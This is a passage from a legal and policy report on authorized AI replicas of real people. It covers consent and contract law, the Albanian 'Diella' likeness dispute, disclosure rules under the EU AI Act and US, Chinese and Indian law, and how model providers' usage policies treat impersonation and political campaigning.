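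1. The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The person had neither a lawyer nor a union whose collective agreement covers digital replicas.

A clause therefore fails only if it is vague and the signer had no lawyer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft, also joined these two conditions with "and." A broad description can be enough if the uses fit the contract and the character of the recorded performance.

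Pruitt could plausibly benefit from this law, although its best-known beneficiaries are actors. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927* covers agreements for "personal or professional services," which could include an executive's employment contract. But the law concerns a person's voice or likeness, so it probably doesn't cover a text-only chatbot that imitates her writing. It also applies to new performances "fixed" on or after the day it took effect, and a court might have to decide whether a live answer that nobody records is fixed. The clause could fail only for new performances by the replica.

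New York adopted a law in 2024 that voids replica clauses under essentially the same three conditions. A deployer in either state can satisfy the law by describing the uses properly and making sure that the signer has her own lawyer, separate from the company's.

The federal NO FAKES bill would go further. It would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. Under the version reintroduced in April 2025, a licence from a living adult must be in writing, be signed by the person or an authorized representative, describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and last no more than ten years. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless it has become law by then.

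In 2025 Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to ban the publication of realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. It would cover people who never signed a contract, unlike the California and New York acts, which help people who signed away too much. A deployer should check the current text and status of both the Danish and the federal measures before relying on them.

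None of these measures would settle whether Pruitt's replica may discuss the Leeds plant. A court might well find "explaining company strategy to employees" specific enough to bind her, but her staff would still be unsure what the replica may tell them, so the authorization record has to be more precise than the law requires.

### Anila Bisha and the minister Diella

A dispute in Albania shows what can happen when a deployer puts a likeness to a new use. Anila Bisha, an actor for almost 40 years, agreed to provide the face and voice of Diella, an assistant on the government's online services portal, e-Albania. She stood for hours while a crew recorded her speech and mouth movements. Within a few months, Diella had handled nearly a million interactions and issued more than 36,000 documents, according to AFP's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026), and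 people congratulated Bisha on it.

On September 11, 2025, Bisha was at home with her family, watching Prime Minister Edi Rama present his new cabinet, when he introduced Diella as a minister. A week later the avatar, which had Bisha's face and voice, addressed parliament from a large screen. In October Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, one for each of his party's members of parliament.

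According to Bisha's court filing, as reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), a contract signed in December 2024 allowed the use of her image and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year. In Himara.gr's *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation*, she says the contract was with a company called Aleat, ran until December 31, 2025, and covered only the e-Albania assistant. Her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, argues that this ruled out using her image and voice in any other product.

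All of this comes from Bisha's side. The government denies misusing her likeness, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’*, and a spokeswoman called the lawsuit "nonsense." In its reported statements, the government doesn't offer a different reading of the contract.

If Bisha's account is right, checking only the dates would have missed the problem, because the contract was still in force when Diella joined the cabinet. The new use was outside the agreed purpose and channel, since Bisha had agreed to help citizens find documents on a website, not to address parliament as a member of the government. From January 2026 the contract was no longer in force, so even the original assistant needed a new agreement.

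Bisha licensed a use of her face, and that use changed a great deal when Diella went from answering technical questions as an assistant to speaking for the state as a minister. As the media scholar Mark Marku said, "Together with the image, you do not sell your personality." The government's best argument may be that only the title changed. One IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker, and that technically it remained a chatbot. But Bisha's permission was for a use of her face, so a change in that use matters even if the software stayed the same.

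Diella also differs from the other replicas discussed so far because it doesn't claim to be Bisha. It has its own name and wears traditional dress. Strangers still address Bisha as "Minister Diella," and she told AFP that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her. Someone who licenses their face for a fictional character should therefore ask for the right to approve the character's role as well as its script.

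Bisha sued in February 2026. According to the Tirana Times, the defendants are Rama, the Council of Ministers, the national information society agency and the state-owned company Apel. She asked the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend the use of her image and voice until it ruled on the case. The court refused on February 23, in the last reported ruling in her case, and did not decide whether the government broke the contract. Her lawyer said the main suit would follow within days and claim one million euros in damages.

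*Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected a separate challenge, in which 39 opposition lawmakers asked it to annul the decrees behind the appointment. The court found that the lawmakers lacked standing and that it couldn't review the decrees in the way they wanted. It also stressed that using AI can't create or transfer public powers or accountability. The decrees remain in force, but the case concerned the constitution, not what Bisha had agreed to.

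### Withdrawing permission

Bisha spent months trying to reach the government before she sued, and by her account it ignored her messages. Pruitt's record names one person who has to act when she withdraws, which avoids this problem. Without someone responsible for acting on it, a right to withdraw is of little use to anyone who can't afford a lawsuit.

Albanian law treats a person's image and voice as personal data and follows the European Union's standards, so Bisha may have a claim beyond the contract. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that any use beyond the agreed purpose or duration is a breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful. A deployer may be able to rely on a contract instead of consent, though,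 and the person portrayed may then have to wait out a notice period. California's AB 2602 provides no way to withdraw from a valid clause.

Deployers have a reasonable objection to withdrawal at will. A company that has paid an actor to voice a training course can't easily plan if she may cancel without notice. One compromise is to treat scripted and conversational replicas differently. Recordings she has already approved could stay in use until the end of the term, but a conversational replica should stop at once, because it would otherwise keep making new statements as her after she has told the company to stop. She should also be able to narrow her permission, for instance by removing one subject, without ending all of it.

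Permission can also end because circumstances change. If Pruitt resigned in October 2026, her record would still show an end date of January 2027, and employees would be asking a former chief executive's replica about a strategy that her successor might be rewriting. Under the record's terms, her permission therefore ends when she leaves, and the general counsel has to update the status that day. In Ren's experiment, every system stopped when the record was marked as withdrawn, with or without the rule, so the more likely failure is that nobody updates the record or that the replica's software never checks it.

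Deleting Pruitt's material is harder than switching off the replica, because the companies supplying the voice, the face and the language model may each hold copies, and the deployer has to ask each of them to delete theirs. The deployer also has to delete any model it trained on her messages. The general counsel should keep the transcripts for the agreed year, because an employee who acted on something the replica told him in September may need to prove in March what it said. They should be stored where nobody can use them to build another replica of her.

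## What the law requires audiences to be told

The authorization record for Joan Pruitt's replica lists what her company may do with her voice, but an employee who asks the replica about the Leeds plant never sees that record. Disclosure laws protect the employee rather than Pruitt, so none of the laws described here lets a deployer skip disclosure because the person portrayed agreed. The laws differ on who has to disclose, when and in what words, and hardly any of them require the deployer to explain how far the real person endorses the answer.

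### Telling people that an AI is answering

The most general rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they're dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. Delphi would probably be the provider of a replica on its platform, and a political party would be the provider of a chatbot it builds for itself. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people in the EU use the output.

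A company that supplies only the underlying language model has no duty under this paragraph, though the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage such companies to help. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

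The Commission considers one prominent notice before the first exchange usually enough, but says riskier conversations need reminders. Its examples include financial and health advice, complaints handling, and companions that people may grow attached to. The provider can choose any explicit wording, such as "You are interacting with an AI system." Calling the replica an "assistant" is not enough, nor is a clause in the terms and conditions or a general statement that a website uses AI. The guidelines don't discuss the phrase "digital twin," but it also seems insufficient, because a visitor could take it for a branded way of reaching the person.

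Providers must also make sure the system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused. On the Commission's reading, if a politician wants a replica that insists it is really him, a provider can't lawfully offer him one in the EU.

The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission would limit this to cases where almost no doubt remains, and would rule it out for systems open to a general public that includes children or others who might not realize they're dealing with AI. A human profile picture, a natural voice and personalized answers all make the AI less obvious, and a good replica has all three. The exception fits Pruitt's intranet replica better, because one of the Commission's examples is an internal assistant for trained employees who know they're using AI. But that example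 mentions HR and IT support, and an employee who hears the chief executive's voice could be less sure that it's AI.

The duty also depends on who sends the reply. When Jeremy Allaire's bot drafted text that he read and corrected, his readers were still dealing with Allaire, so Article 50(1) wouldn't have applied. It would apply if the same bot talked to people live, even if a human could step in but normally didn't. Mark Sewards's office in Britain can read recordings afterwards, but an MP's office in the EU couldn't avoid disclosure by doing the same.

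The Commission wants more disclosure from AI agents that carry out tasks, such as managing correspondence or negotiating contracts, than from other systems. These agents have to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act because, in the Commission's view, people need to know who delegated the authority and who is responsible for the consequences. A replica that negotiates for Pruitt would have to introduce itself as an AI acting for her. That is more honest than saying "I'm Joan," but the other side would still have to guess how far she has agreed to be bound.

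### Whether an authorized replica is a deepfake

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act places a second duty on deployers of replicas that have a voice or a face. They must disclose that AI generated or altered any image, audio or video that constitutes a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles something that exists, such as a person or a place, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful."

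An executive might object that this doesn't describe her avatar, because nothing about it is false. She approved the script, the figures in it are correct, and she'll stand by them next week.

Content can be a deepfake if it falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. The Commission takes truthfulness to concern whether the content is factually correct, and authenticity to concern whether it is what it purports to be in its source or creation, including whether real people were involved and did what viewers see them do. The executive's video is truthful but not authentic, because it shows her talking to a camera and she never did. It is therefore a deepfake if viewers would take it for a real recording. The Commission's own examples include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The test doesn't depend on whether the deployer intended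 to deceive.

The European Commission's *Article 50*, which reproduces the amended text, doesn't include permission from the person portrayed among the exceptions to the disclosure requirement. The exceptions cover uses that the law authorizes for fighting crime, and they allow a less intrusive disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Permission matters under other laws, because a deployer also needs a legal basis for using the person's personal data and has to respect their rights over their image and voice.

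If a chief executive's Monday video is always an avatar, her best argument that it isn't a deepfake is that everyone at the firm knows this. The Commission accepts that content may not be a deepfake if its audience doesn't expect it to be authentic, so the video arguably doesn't falsely appear authentic. The firm needn't worry much about outsiders, because deployers only have to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee. But misleading part of that audience may be enough to make the video a deepfake. The Commission is especially concerned about people who know little about AI, and new employees might also be misled.

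This argument implies that a labelled replica might not be a deepfake, because a prominent label also gives viewers reason not to expect authenticity. The deployer would then have no duty to label it. This circularity does no harm in practice, because the duty applies again as soon as the deployer removes the label.

A conversational replica with a cloned voice is an easier case. The person never said the words and may disagree with them, so the audio may be neither authentic nor truthful. The provider must then tell people that they're dealing with an AI, and the deployer must label the voice or video. One well-designed notice could probably satisfy both duties.

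Jennifer Wexton's cloned voice is harder to classify. The Commission exempts assistive technology from the separate rule on machine-readable marking when the technology only conveys a disabled person's own input. The Commission doesn't say whether such speech is a deepfake, though Wexton's clone did little to mislead listeners. The exemption would no longer apply if a language model had composed her replies.

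Deployers have to disclose by the time someone first sees or hears the content. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), they can use an icon with the letters "AI" from a voluntary code of practice, or an equivalent label. In a video, the icon or label has to appear at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals, and end credits alone aren't enough. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start, with reminders if it is long or live.

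The icon shows that AI made or altered the video, but not whether the executive approved it, so her authorized message and a stranger's labelled imitation would carry the same two letters. European law deals fairly well with two of the five beliefs set out earlier, that a human is present and that it is this particular person. It does much less about the other three, that the person chose the words, will hear what the listener said, and will stand by the answer.

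### Published text, hidden marks and emotion reading

The deepfake rule doesn't cover text. Deployers must label AI-generated text only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission doesn't consider a news summary published if a chatbot shows it only to the user who asked for it, and it also excludes texts on internal corporate networks. So a text replica of an Irish politician could discuss the housing budget with ten thousand voters, one at a time, without triggering this duty. The voters would have to rely on the provider's notice that they're talking to an AI.

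Published text also needs no label if a human has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check isn't enough, and a deployer who uses AI to rework the text after approval loses the exception.

Article 50(4) has no exception for audio and video that a person has reviewed. A minister who carefully reviews an AI-drafted article can publish it under her name without a label, but if her avatar reads the same article aloud, her office has to label the video. This seems defensible, because she can adopt the words by reviewing them, but a reviewed video still shows her giving a reading that never happened.

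Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. For audio and video, the code of practice calls for digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Chat text can't carry metadata, and the code doesn't require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, which exempts many chatbot replies. Providers may also skip marking live content that nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and the audience knows that AI is generating it. These marks could help a reporter check a leaked clip, but a caller can't perceive them, so the Commission doesn't accept them as a substitute for telling people.

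Deployers of video replicas may overlook Article 50(3), which requires them to inform visitors if the software infers emotions or intentions from their faces or voices. Software that only works out whose turn it is to speak doesn't seem to fall under this rule, but a replica that responds to a worried expression might. The Act largely prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education, so an employer can't comply just by giving notice.

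According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI in July 2026 but left the disclosure duties on schedule. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that only providers of generative systems on the market before August 2 got more time, and only for machine-readable marking. Their extension ended on December 2, 2026. Deployers don't have to go back and label deepfakes they made before August 2, but they must label text from before that date if they publish it later.

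Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Anyone affected can complain to a regulator, so a misled caller can do so without the cooperation of the person portrayed.

### American rules on bots

American rules are narrower and mostly concern selling things. California's bot law is the best known, and also one of the hardest to break. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person violates it only by using a bot online in a way that meets all of these conditions:

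1. The person intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity.
2. The purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
3. The aim is to encourage a commercial purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

Under California's bot law, anyone who clearly discloses that a replica is a bot avoids liability. Permission from the person portrayed isn't a defence, but a deployer will often have another one. Suppose a business coach sells a course through an unlabelled replica of himself, honestly assuming that buyers will realize it is software. If they don't, he has misled them without intending to. He might also argue that he deceived nobody about the content, because the replica described the course accurately. Election rules also apply to replicas of candidates. A bill to tighten the bot law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's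 *CA AB410* (2025).

Other states' laws depend less on the deployer's state of mind. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), Maine requires clear disclosure in trade or commerce whenever a bot may mislead consumers into thinking it is human, and a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that it misled anyone. New Jersey's duty covers sales and advertising of merchandise and real estate, and applies at the start of the interaction. A seller in Utah who uses generative AI has to disclose it if the consumer asks, unless a clear notice has already done so. The coach would have trouble under Maine's law, but Utah's wouldn't require him to disclose the AI until a consumer asked.

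New York and California have separate rules for companion chatbots. New York requires users to be told at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they aren't communicating with a human. A replica of a business coach probably isn't a companion chatbot, but a replica of a singer that remembers fans' birthdays and asks about their love lives could well be one.

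None of the general bot laws would have helped the Pruitt Valve employee who asked about Leeds, because he wasn't buying anything.

### Advertisements and endorsements

New York also requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers" in visual and audiovisual advertisements. As Ren notes, the rule has been in force since June 2026 and doesn't cover recognizable real people. The statute defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation that gives the impression of a human performer whom viewers wouldn't recognize as any identifiable real one. An advertiser who clones a famous tennis player therefore doesn't have to label the clone under this law.

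The omission looks backwards for audiences, since viewers are more likely to buy something if a player they admire recommends it. It makes more sense if the law was meant to cover invented actors and leave real ones to likeness law. But likeness law protects the player, and once she has sold her permission, it does nothing for viewers who think she filmed the advertisement. California's legislature passed its own bill on synthetic performers on August 31, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026). Advertisers should check whether it became law and whom it covers.

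The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can sometimes fill this gap. Under its test, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices or actions. DLA Piper concludes that this test requires a seller to disclose a chatbot only if consumers wouldn't expect one and its presence matters to them. The test is close to the definition of deception used earlier, a false belief that affects what the audience does, but it applies only in commerce.

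The test can cover false beliefs that an "AI" label doesn't correct. For example, a consultant might charge $200 for a call with her clearly labelled replica and let customers believe that she reviews every conversation. Even though they knew they were talking to software, customers who paid because of that belief would have a complaint under the test, but not under any bot law described here.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides require an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinion, findings, beliefs or experience, which her permission alone doesn't guarantee. If the advertisement represents that she uses the product, she must have been using it when she gave the endorsement. A tennis player can therefore license her face and approve the script, and the advertisement can still be deceptive if it represents that she uses a racket she has never touched. An advertiser using a celebrity's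 endorsement also needs good reason to believe that she still holds the view. The guides interpret the general ban on deception and don't create a separate offence.

This rule is hard to apply to conversational replicas. Lennybot might recommend another company's scheduling software to a caller even though Rachitsky has never formed an opinion of it. That recommendation may not be advertising at all if the company didn't prompt it, but it is much more likely to count as an endorsement if the company pays for it. The safest instruction to the model would be to recommend only products that Rachitsky has endorsed himself, and to tell callers about any payment.

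### Phone calls

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main US law on robocalls. Callers who use these voices generally need prior express consent from the people they phone, even if the person whose voice is imitated has given permission. The message must also state at the beginning who is responsible for the call.

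Pruitt's sales office wanted her replica to phone ten customers with New Year's wishes and a price list. Even if she had approved, the company would have needed the customers' consent before calling their cell phones with her cloned voice. Lennybot doesn't need this consent because people call it.

The FCC's 2024 ruling doesn't require the voice to announce that it is AI. The FCC proposed such a requirement in August 2024, and deployers should check whether it has been adopted. The ruling also carries less weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this law. A court could now decide for itself whether a cloned voice that holds a conversation is "artificial," though it's hard to see how it would decide that it isn't.

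### The OnlyFans chatters

The closest American cases to an undisclosed replica involve human ghostwriters. On OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for sexual content, subscribers can pay to exchange private messages with creators. Some subscribers sued after concluding that hired "chatters" were writing the creators' messages. According to the complaints, the chatters came from talent agencies that the creators used. If that is right, strangers were writing replies in the creators' names with the creators' permission, much as a conversational replica does.

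*OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking*, published by 404 Media and Court Watch, describes one of the suits, brought by two subscribers from Illinois. They claimed that they wouldn't have subscribed, or would have paid less, had they known about the chatters, which is a claim of materiality in the FTC's sense. But their complaint offered no proof that chatters had written to them, as the article points out, and it is hard to see how an ordinary subscriber could get any.

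More rulings are available in *N.Z. v. Fenix*, a California case that dates from July 2024, according to Law360's *N.Z. et al v. Fenix International Limited et al*. OnlyFans subscribers accused its operator, Fenix, and several agencies of racketeering, fraud, breach of contract and violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Fenix first argued that its terms required such disputes to be heard in English or Welsh courts. In April 2025 the judge refused to enforce that clause against California residents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025), but enforced it against three plaintiffs from elsewhere.

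In December 2025 the court dismissed the complaint but let the subscribers amend it. Internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026) reports that on May 19, 2026, the court permanently dismissed the amended complaint's racketeering and fraud claims and most of its contract claims. A claim against the agencies under a federal law on video-viewing privacy survived. The court also let the subscribers rewrite their unfair competition claim against the agencies and two contract theories against OnlyFans. These rulings concern what the subscribers had to allege, and the court hasn't decided whether writing as a consenting creator is deceptive.

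The fraud claims failed for reasons unrelated to the creators' permission. In May they failed because the subscribers hadn't specified which false statements each of them saw and relied on. Somebody misled by an AI replica may find it easier to specify these statements if the deployer keeps transcripts and the replica claimed in writing to be the real person.

In December the court noted that OnlyFans' terms of service explicitly disclosed the use of third parties, which also helped the company. The European Commission wouldn't accept a notice in the terms of service as disclosure of an AI, so a deployer that relies on the American ruling could still break European law.

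Section 230, a US law that shields online platforms from liability for what others post, protected OnlyFans from claims that it should have monitored messages between other people, but not from claims based on its own promises of authentic, direct contact with creators. A replica company that advertises direct access to a celebrity is also making its own promise, and the celebrity's permission doesn't make that promise true. Such a company might have less protection than OnlyFans because its own software writes the messages, but the OnlyFans rulings don't settle that.

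In *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim*, the law professor Eric Goldman expects many more lawsuits over undisclosed AI where people thought they were dealing with humans. Judging by the cases so far, plaintiffs would do best to sue over a specific promise they can show they read before paying.

### China and India

China has separate rules for permission and disclosure, so a deployer who has the person's consent must still meet the disclosure rules. Under the 2023 rules on "deep synthesis," companies that offer tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to notify the person portrayed and get that person's separate consent. Labelling rules that took effect on September 1, 2025 require visible or audible labels for the audience and hidden ones in the file's metadata. In a chat, the provider can put the label in the text or on the surrounding screen. The accompanying national standard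 requires written labels to combine "AI" with a word for "generated" or "synthesized." Users who post AI-generated content must declare it.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it prominently, with a spoken notice at the start of audio, and embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must also ask users to declare such content and check their declarations. The label is required even if the person shown gave permission. The definition excludes text, as in the EU's deepfake rule, so the Indian rules wouldn't cover a politician's text-only replica.

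### The rules side by side

| Rule | Does the portrayed person's consent remove the duty? | Who must act | When | What the audience must learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, conversations (Art. 50(1)) | No | Provider | Before the first exchange, and when someone asks | That it is an AI; for an agent, also whom it acts for |
| EU, hidden marks (Art. 50(2)) | No | Provider | When the system generates content | Nothing directly; software can read the mark |
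| EU, emotion reading (Art. 50(3)) | No | Deployer | By first exposure | That the system is reading emotions |
| EU, deepfakes (Art. 50(4)) | No | Deployer | By first exposure | That AI made or altered the content |
| EU, public-interest text (Art. 50(4)) | No, but human review with editorial responsibility does | Deployer | On publication | That AI wrote or altered the text |
| California bot law | No, but the law requires intent to mislead | Person using the bot | No set moment | That it is a bot |
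| Maine | No | Person using the bot in commerce | When it may pass for human | That they aren't engaging with a human |
| New Jersey | No | Person using the bot to sell or advertise | At the start | That it is a bot |
| Utah, consumer sales | No | Seller | When the consumer asks, unless already told | That the seller is using AI |
| New York, advertisements | The rule omits recognizable real people, with or without consent | Advertiser | In the advertisement | That the performer is synthetic |
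| FTC, deception | No | Seller | Before the false belief affects a choice | Whatever corrects the false belief |
| FTC, endorsements | No; the opinion must also be honest | Advertiser and endorser | While the advertisement runs | No set words |
| FCC, calls | No; the person called must consent | Caller | Consent before the call, identification at the start | Who is responsible for the call |
| China | No | Provider, and users who post | In the content or on the screen | That AI generated or synthesized it |
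| India, audio and video | No | Tool provider, large platforms and users who post | On the content; at the start of audio | That it is synthetic |

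## What model providers and avatar companies allow

Model providers set their own rules for customers in usage policies, and can enforce them by blocking outputs or closing an account. A deployer can therefore lose access to the model behind its replica even if it complies with every disclosure law. Separate documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, describe how the model itself should behave.

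Usage policies can be stricter than the law. The business coach who sold a course through an unlabelled replica could avoid liability under California's bot law by showing that he didn't intend to mislead anyone, but Anthropic's rule for consumer chatbots still requires him to disclose that the replica is an AI.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on November 12, 2026. It prohibits impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin," or to convince people that they're dealing with a human when they aren't. It exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

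This clause doesn't mention permission from the person impersonated, although earlier versions did. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited impersonation that misled others about its origin "without consent or legal right," and the September 2025 version kept those words. A deployer with a signed release could have argued that the release excused misleading the audience. The current wording rules out that argument. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2024 policy separately banned convincing people that they were talking to a human, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest changes as clarifications.

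Suppose Joan Pruitt lets her communications office use Claude to answer customers' emails as "Joan," with no label and no review. The office is breaking the rule even though she agreed to this, because the customers believe she wrote to them. A clear label would fix that, but it wouldn't fix an email in which "Joan" announces that the Leeds plant will stay open when she hasn't decided that. Such an email arguably attributes content to her falsely, but the clause covers impersonation intended to do so, and an occasional mistake by the model probably doesn't qualify. An office that knew about such mistakes and left the replica running would have a weaker defence.

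Anthropic requires consumer chatbots that communicate directly with external users to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The deployer doesn't have to say that the chatbot runs on Claude. Employees aren't external users, so the Claude bot that Jeremy Allaire opened to Circle's staff seems to fall outside this rule. Circle still couldn't use it to convince employees they were talking to Allaire.

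Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any personalized legal, medical or investment advice from Claude before the client receives it. A conversational replica of a financial adviser answers callers without this review, so it may explain how index funds work but not advise a caller to sell one.

Anthropic bans building systems that infer people's emotions, which can affect video replicas. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and for analysis that people have agreed to. European law often requires a deployer only to inform visitors, not to get their agreement.

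Anthropic has loosened its political rules a good deal in two years. In June 2024 customers couldn't use Claude to promote any candidate, party or position, so a candidate's replica built on Claude couldn't have asked for votes, even if the campaign labelled it clearly. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says users found that this blanket ban hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The company replaced it with restrictions on deception, disruption and voter targeting. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the November 2026 version then dropped the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting."

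Most of the remaining political rules concern deception and interference with voting. Customers may not send voters or officials automated calls or messages "at scale that conceal their artificial origin." They also may not create content or run systems that falsely appear to come from or speak for a real candidate.

Suppose Ruth Adair, an invented candidate for Congress, signs an authorization as careful as Pruitt's and puts a labelled conversational replica on her campaign website. Her permission matters under the second of these rules, because the replica speaks on her behalf. But Anthropic's examples of violations include "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic," so her permission may not remove the need for a label. The examples also include fabricated statements, and if her replica promises a bypass she has never considered, the policy doesn't make clear whether that is a fabricated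 statement or an error.

With the label, Adair's replica could apparently also tailor its pitch to what the campaign knows about each voter, which the previous version would have prohibited. She would still have to follow privacy law and Anthropic's privacy rules.

Rijo also notes that Anthropic can now suspend customers if it suspects a violation, whereas it previously reserved the right to do so if it learned of one. A deployer should therefore have the authorization record and a screenshot of the label ready.

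### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026, prohibit using someone's photorealistic image or voice "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity." A deployer breaks this rule only if the person didn't agree and the result could confuse people. A deployer who has the person's consent therefore can't break it, even if many customers think they're hearing the real person.

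Those customers have to rely on a different line, which prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation." OpenAI doesn't define impersonation there or make an exception for consent. The sentence introducing the list is about manipulating and deceiving people, so the more natural reading is that OpenAI prohibits only impersonation that deceives. On that reading, Pruitt's labelled replica is acceptable and an unlabelled one probably isn't. Read literally, the word could cover every replica in this report, including Lennybot. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has no separate line in these policies requiring every consumer chatbot to identify itself as AI.

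OpenAI's rule on professional credentials also creates a problem for replicas. Customers may not offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and they may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials." A cardiologist's replica that says "in my twenty years as a cardiologist" makes a false claim about the software, even though the words are true of the cardiologist. It is safer for the replica to refer to her in the third person whenever her qualifications come up.

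OpenAI restricts political campaigning even when the person being imitated has given permission. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. The prohibited uses include public-facing campaign chatbots that interact with voters, donors or the media. The restrictions apply to everyone, not only official campaigns, so Adair's replica breaks them even though she agreed to it and every visitor knows it's an AI.

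OpenAI prohibits individualized campaign messages for distribution even if somebody reviews each one before it goes out. Adair can ask ChatGPT to help draft a speech that she will deliver herself. If her avatar delivers the same speech in videos that her campaign sends across the district, the campaign probably violates the ban, because OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explicitly includes images and video. It's less clear whether she may post a single avatar video on her own website. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether their workflow creates or adapts scaled messaging or automates its distribution, but it doesn't say how many messages count as scaled.

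OpenAI's stated reason is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is a reason to hold back a whole category of use for now, whether or not any particular voter is fooled. The drawback is that OpenAI treats an honest, well-labelled replica that answers questions about a candidate's housing plan much like an anonymous bot that spams voters. Anthropic's approach avoids this problem, but somebody then has to judge whether each replica misleads people, which is much harder than checking whether it is campaigning.

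### Dean.Bot

In January 2024, OpenAI enforced an earlier version of these rules against Dean.Bot, a chatbot that ran on its technology and was built to talk to voters as Dean Phillips before the New Hampshire primary. Phillips, a Democratic congressman from Minnesota, was challenging President Biden for the party's nomination. We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate), hired Delphi to build the chatbot.

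According to The Washington Post, visitors had to accept a disclaimer that the bot was an AI tool and not the real Phillips before using it. OpenAI still suspended Delphi's account a few days before the primary, and Delphi took the bot down. OpenAI cited its policies against political campaigning and against impersonating a person without consent.

Dean.Bot was taken down despite its disclaimer. Signed consent from Phillips could have resolved the complaint about impersonation, but not the one about campaigning. Getting that consent might also have been awkward, because a super PAC that arranges a replica with the candidate risks breaking the rule against coordination.

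OpenAI acted against Delphi, the company with the account, rather than the group that wanted the bot. A replica company therefore has good reason to refuse political customers if its model provider does. One of the super PAC's founders had asked Delphi to switch to open-source models instead, which would have left OpenAI with no control over the bot.

OpenAI would still prohibit Dean.Bot today. Anthropic's June 2024 policy would have prohibited it too, but its current policy would probably allow a labelled version that Phillips had authorized.

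### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on December 17, 2024, prohibits impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive." This rule applies whether or not the person gave permission, so an authorized replica can violate it by hiding that it is an AI. A clearly labeled replica made without permission can comply with this rule but may still break Google's separate rules on privacy and on using biometric data without legally required consent.

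Because Google's policy includes the phrase "in order to deceive", deployers can argue that they had no intent to deceive. The business coach, for example, could say that he left out the label because he thought nobody needed it. The policy does not ban campaigning in general, only misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes made in order to deceive. Google may also make exceptions for artistic or educational work, or where the benefits substantially outweigh the harm.

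People can complain to Google if someone uses their likeness without their explicit consent. Google checks their identity with a selfie. The process covers images and videos made with the Gemini app, but not voices or text. It is meant for the person portrayed, so a viewer fooled by an authorized avatar can't use it.

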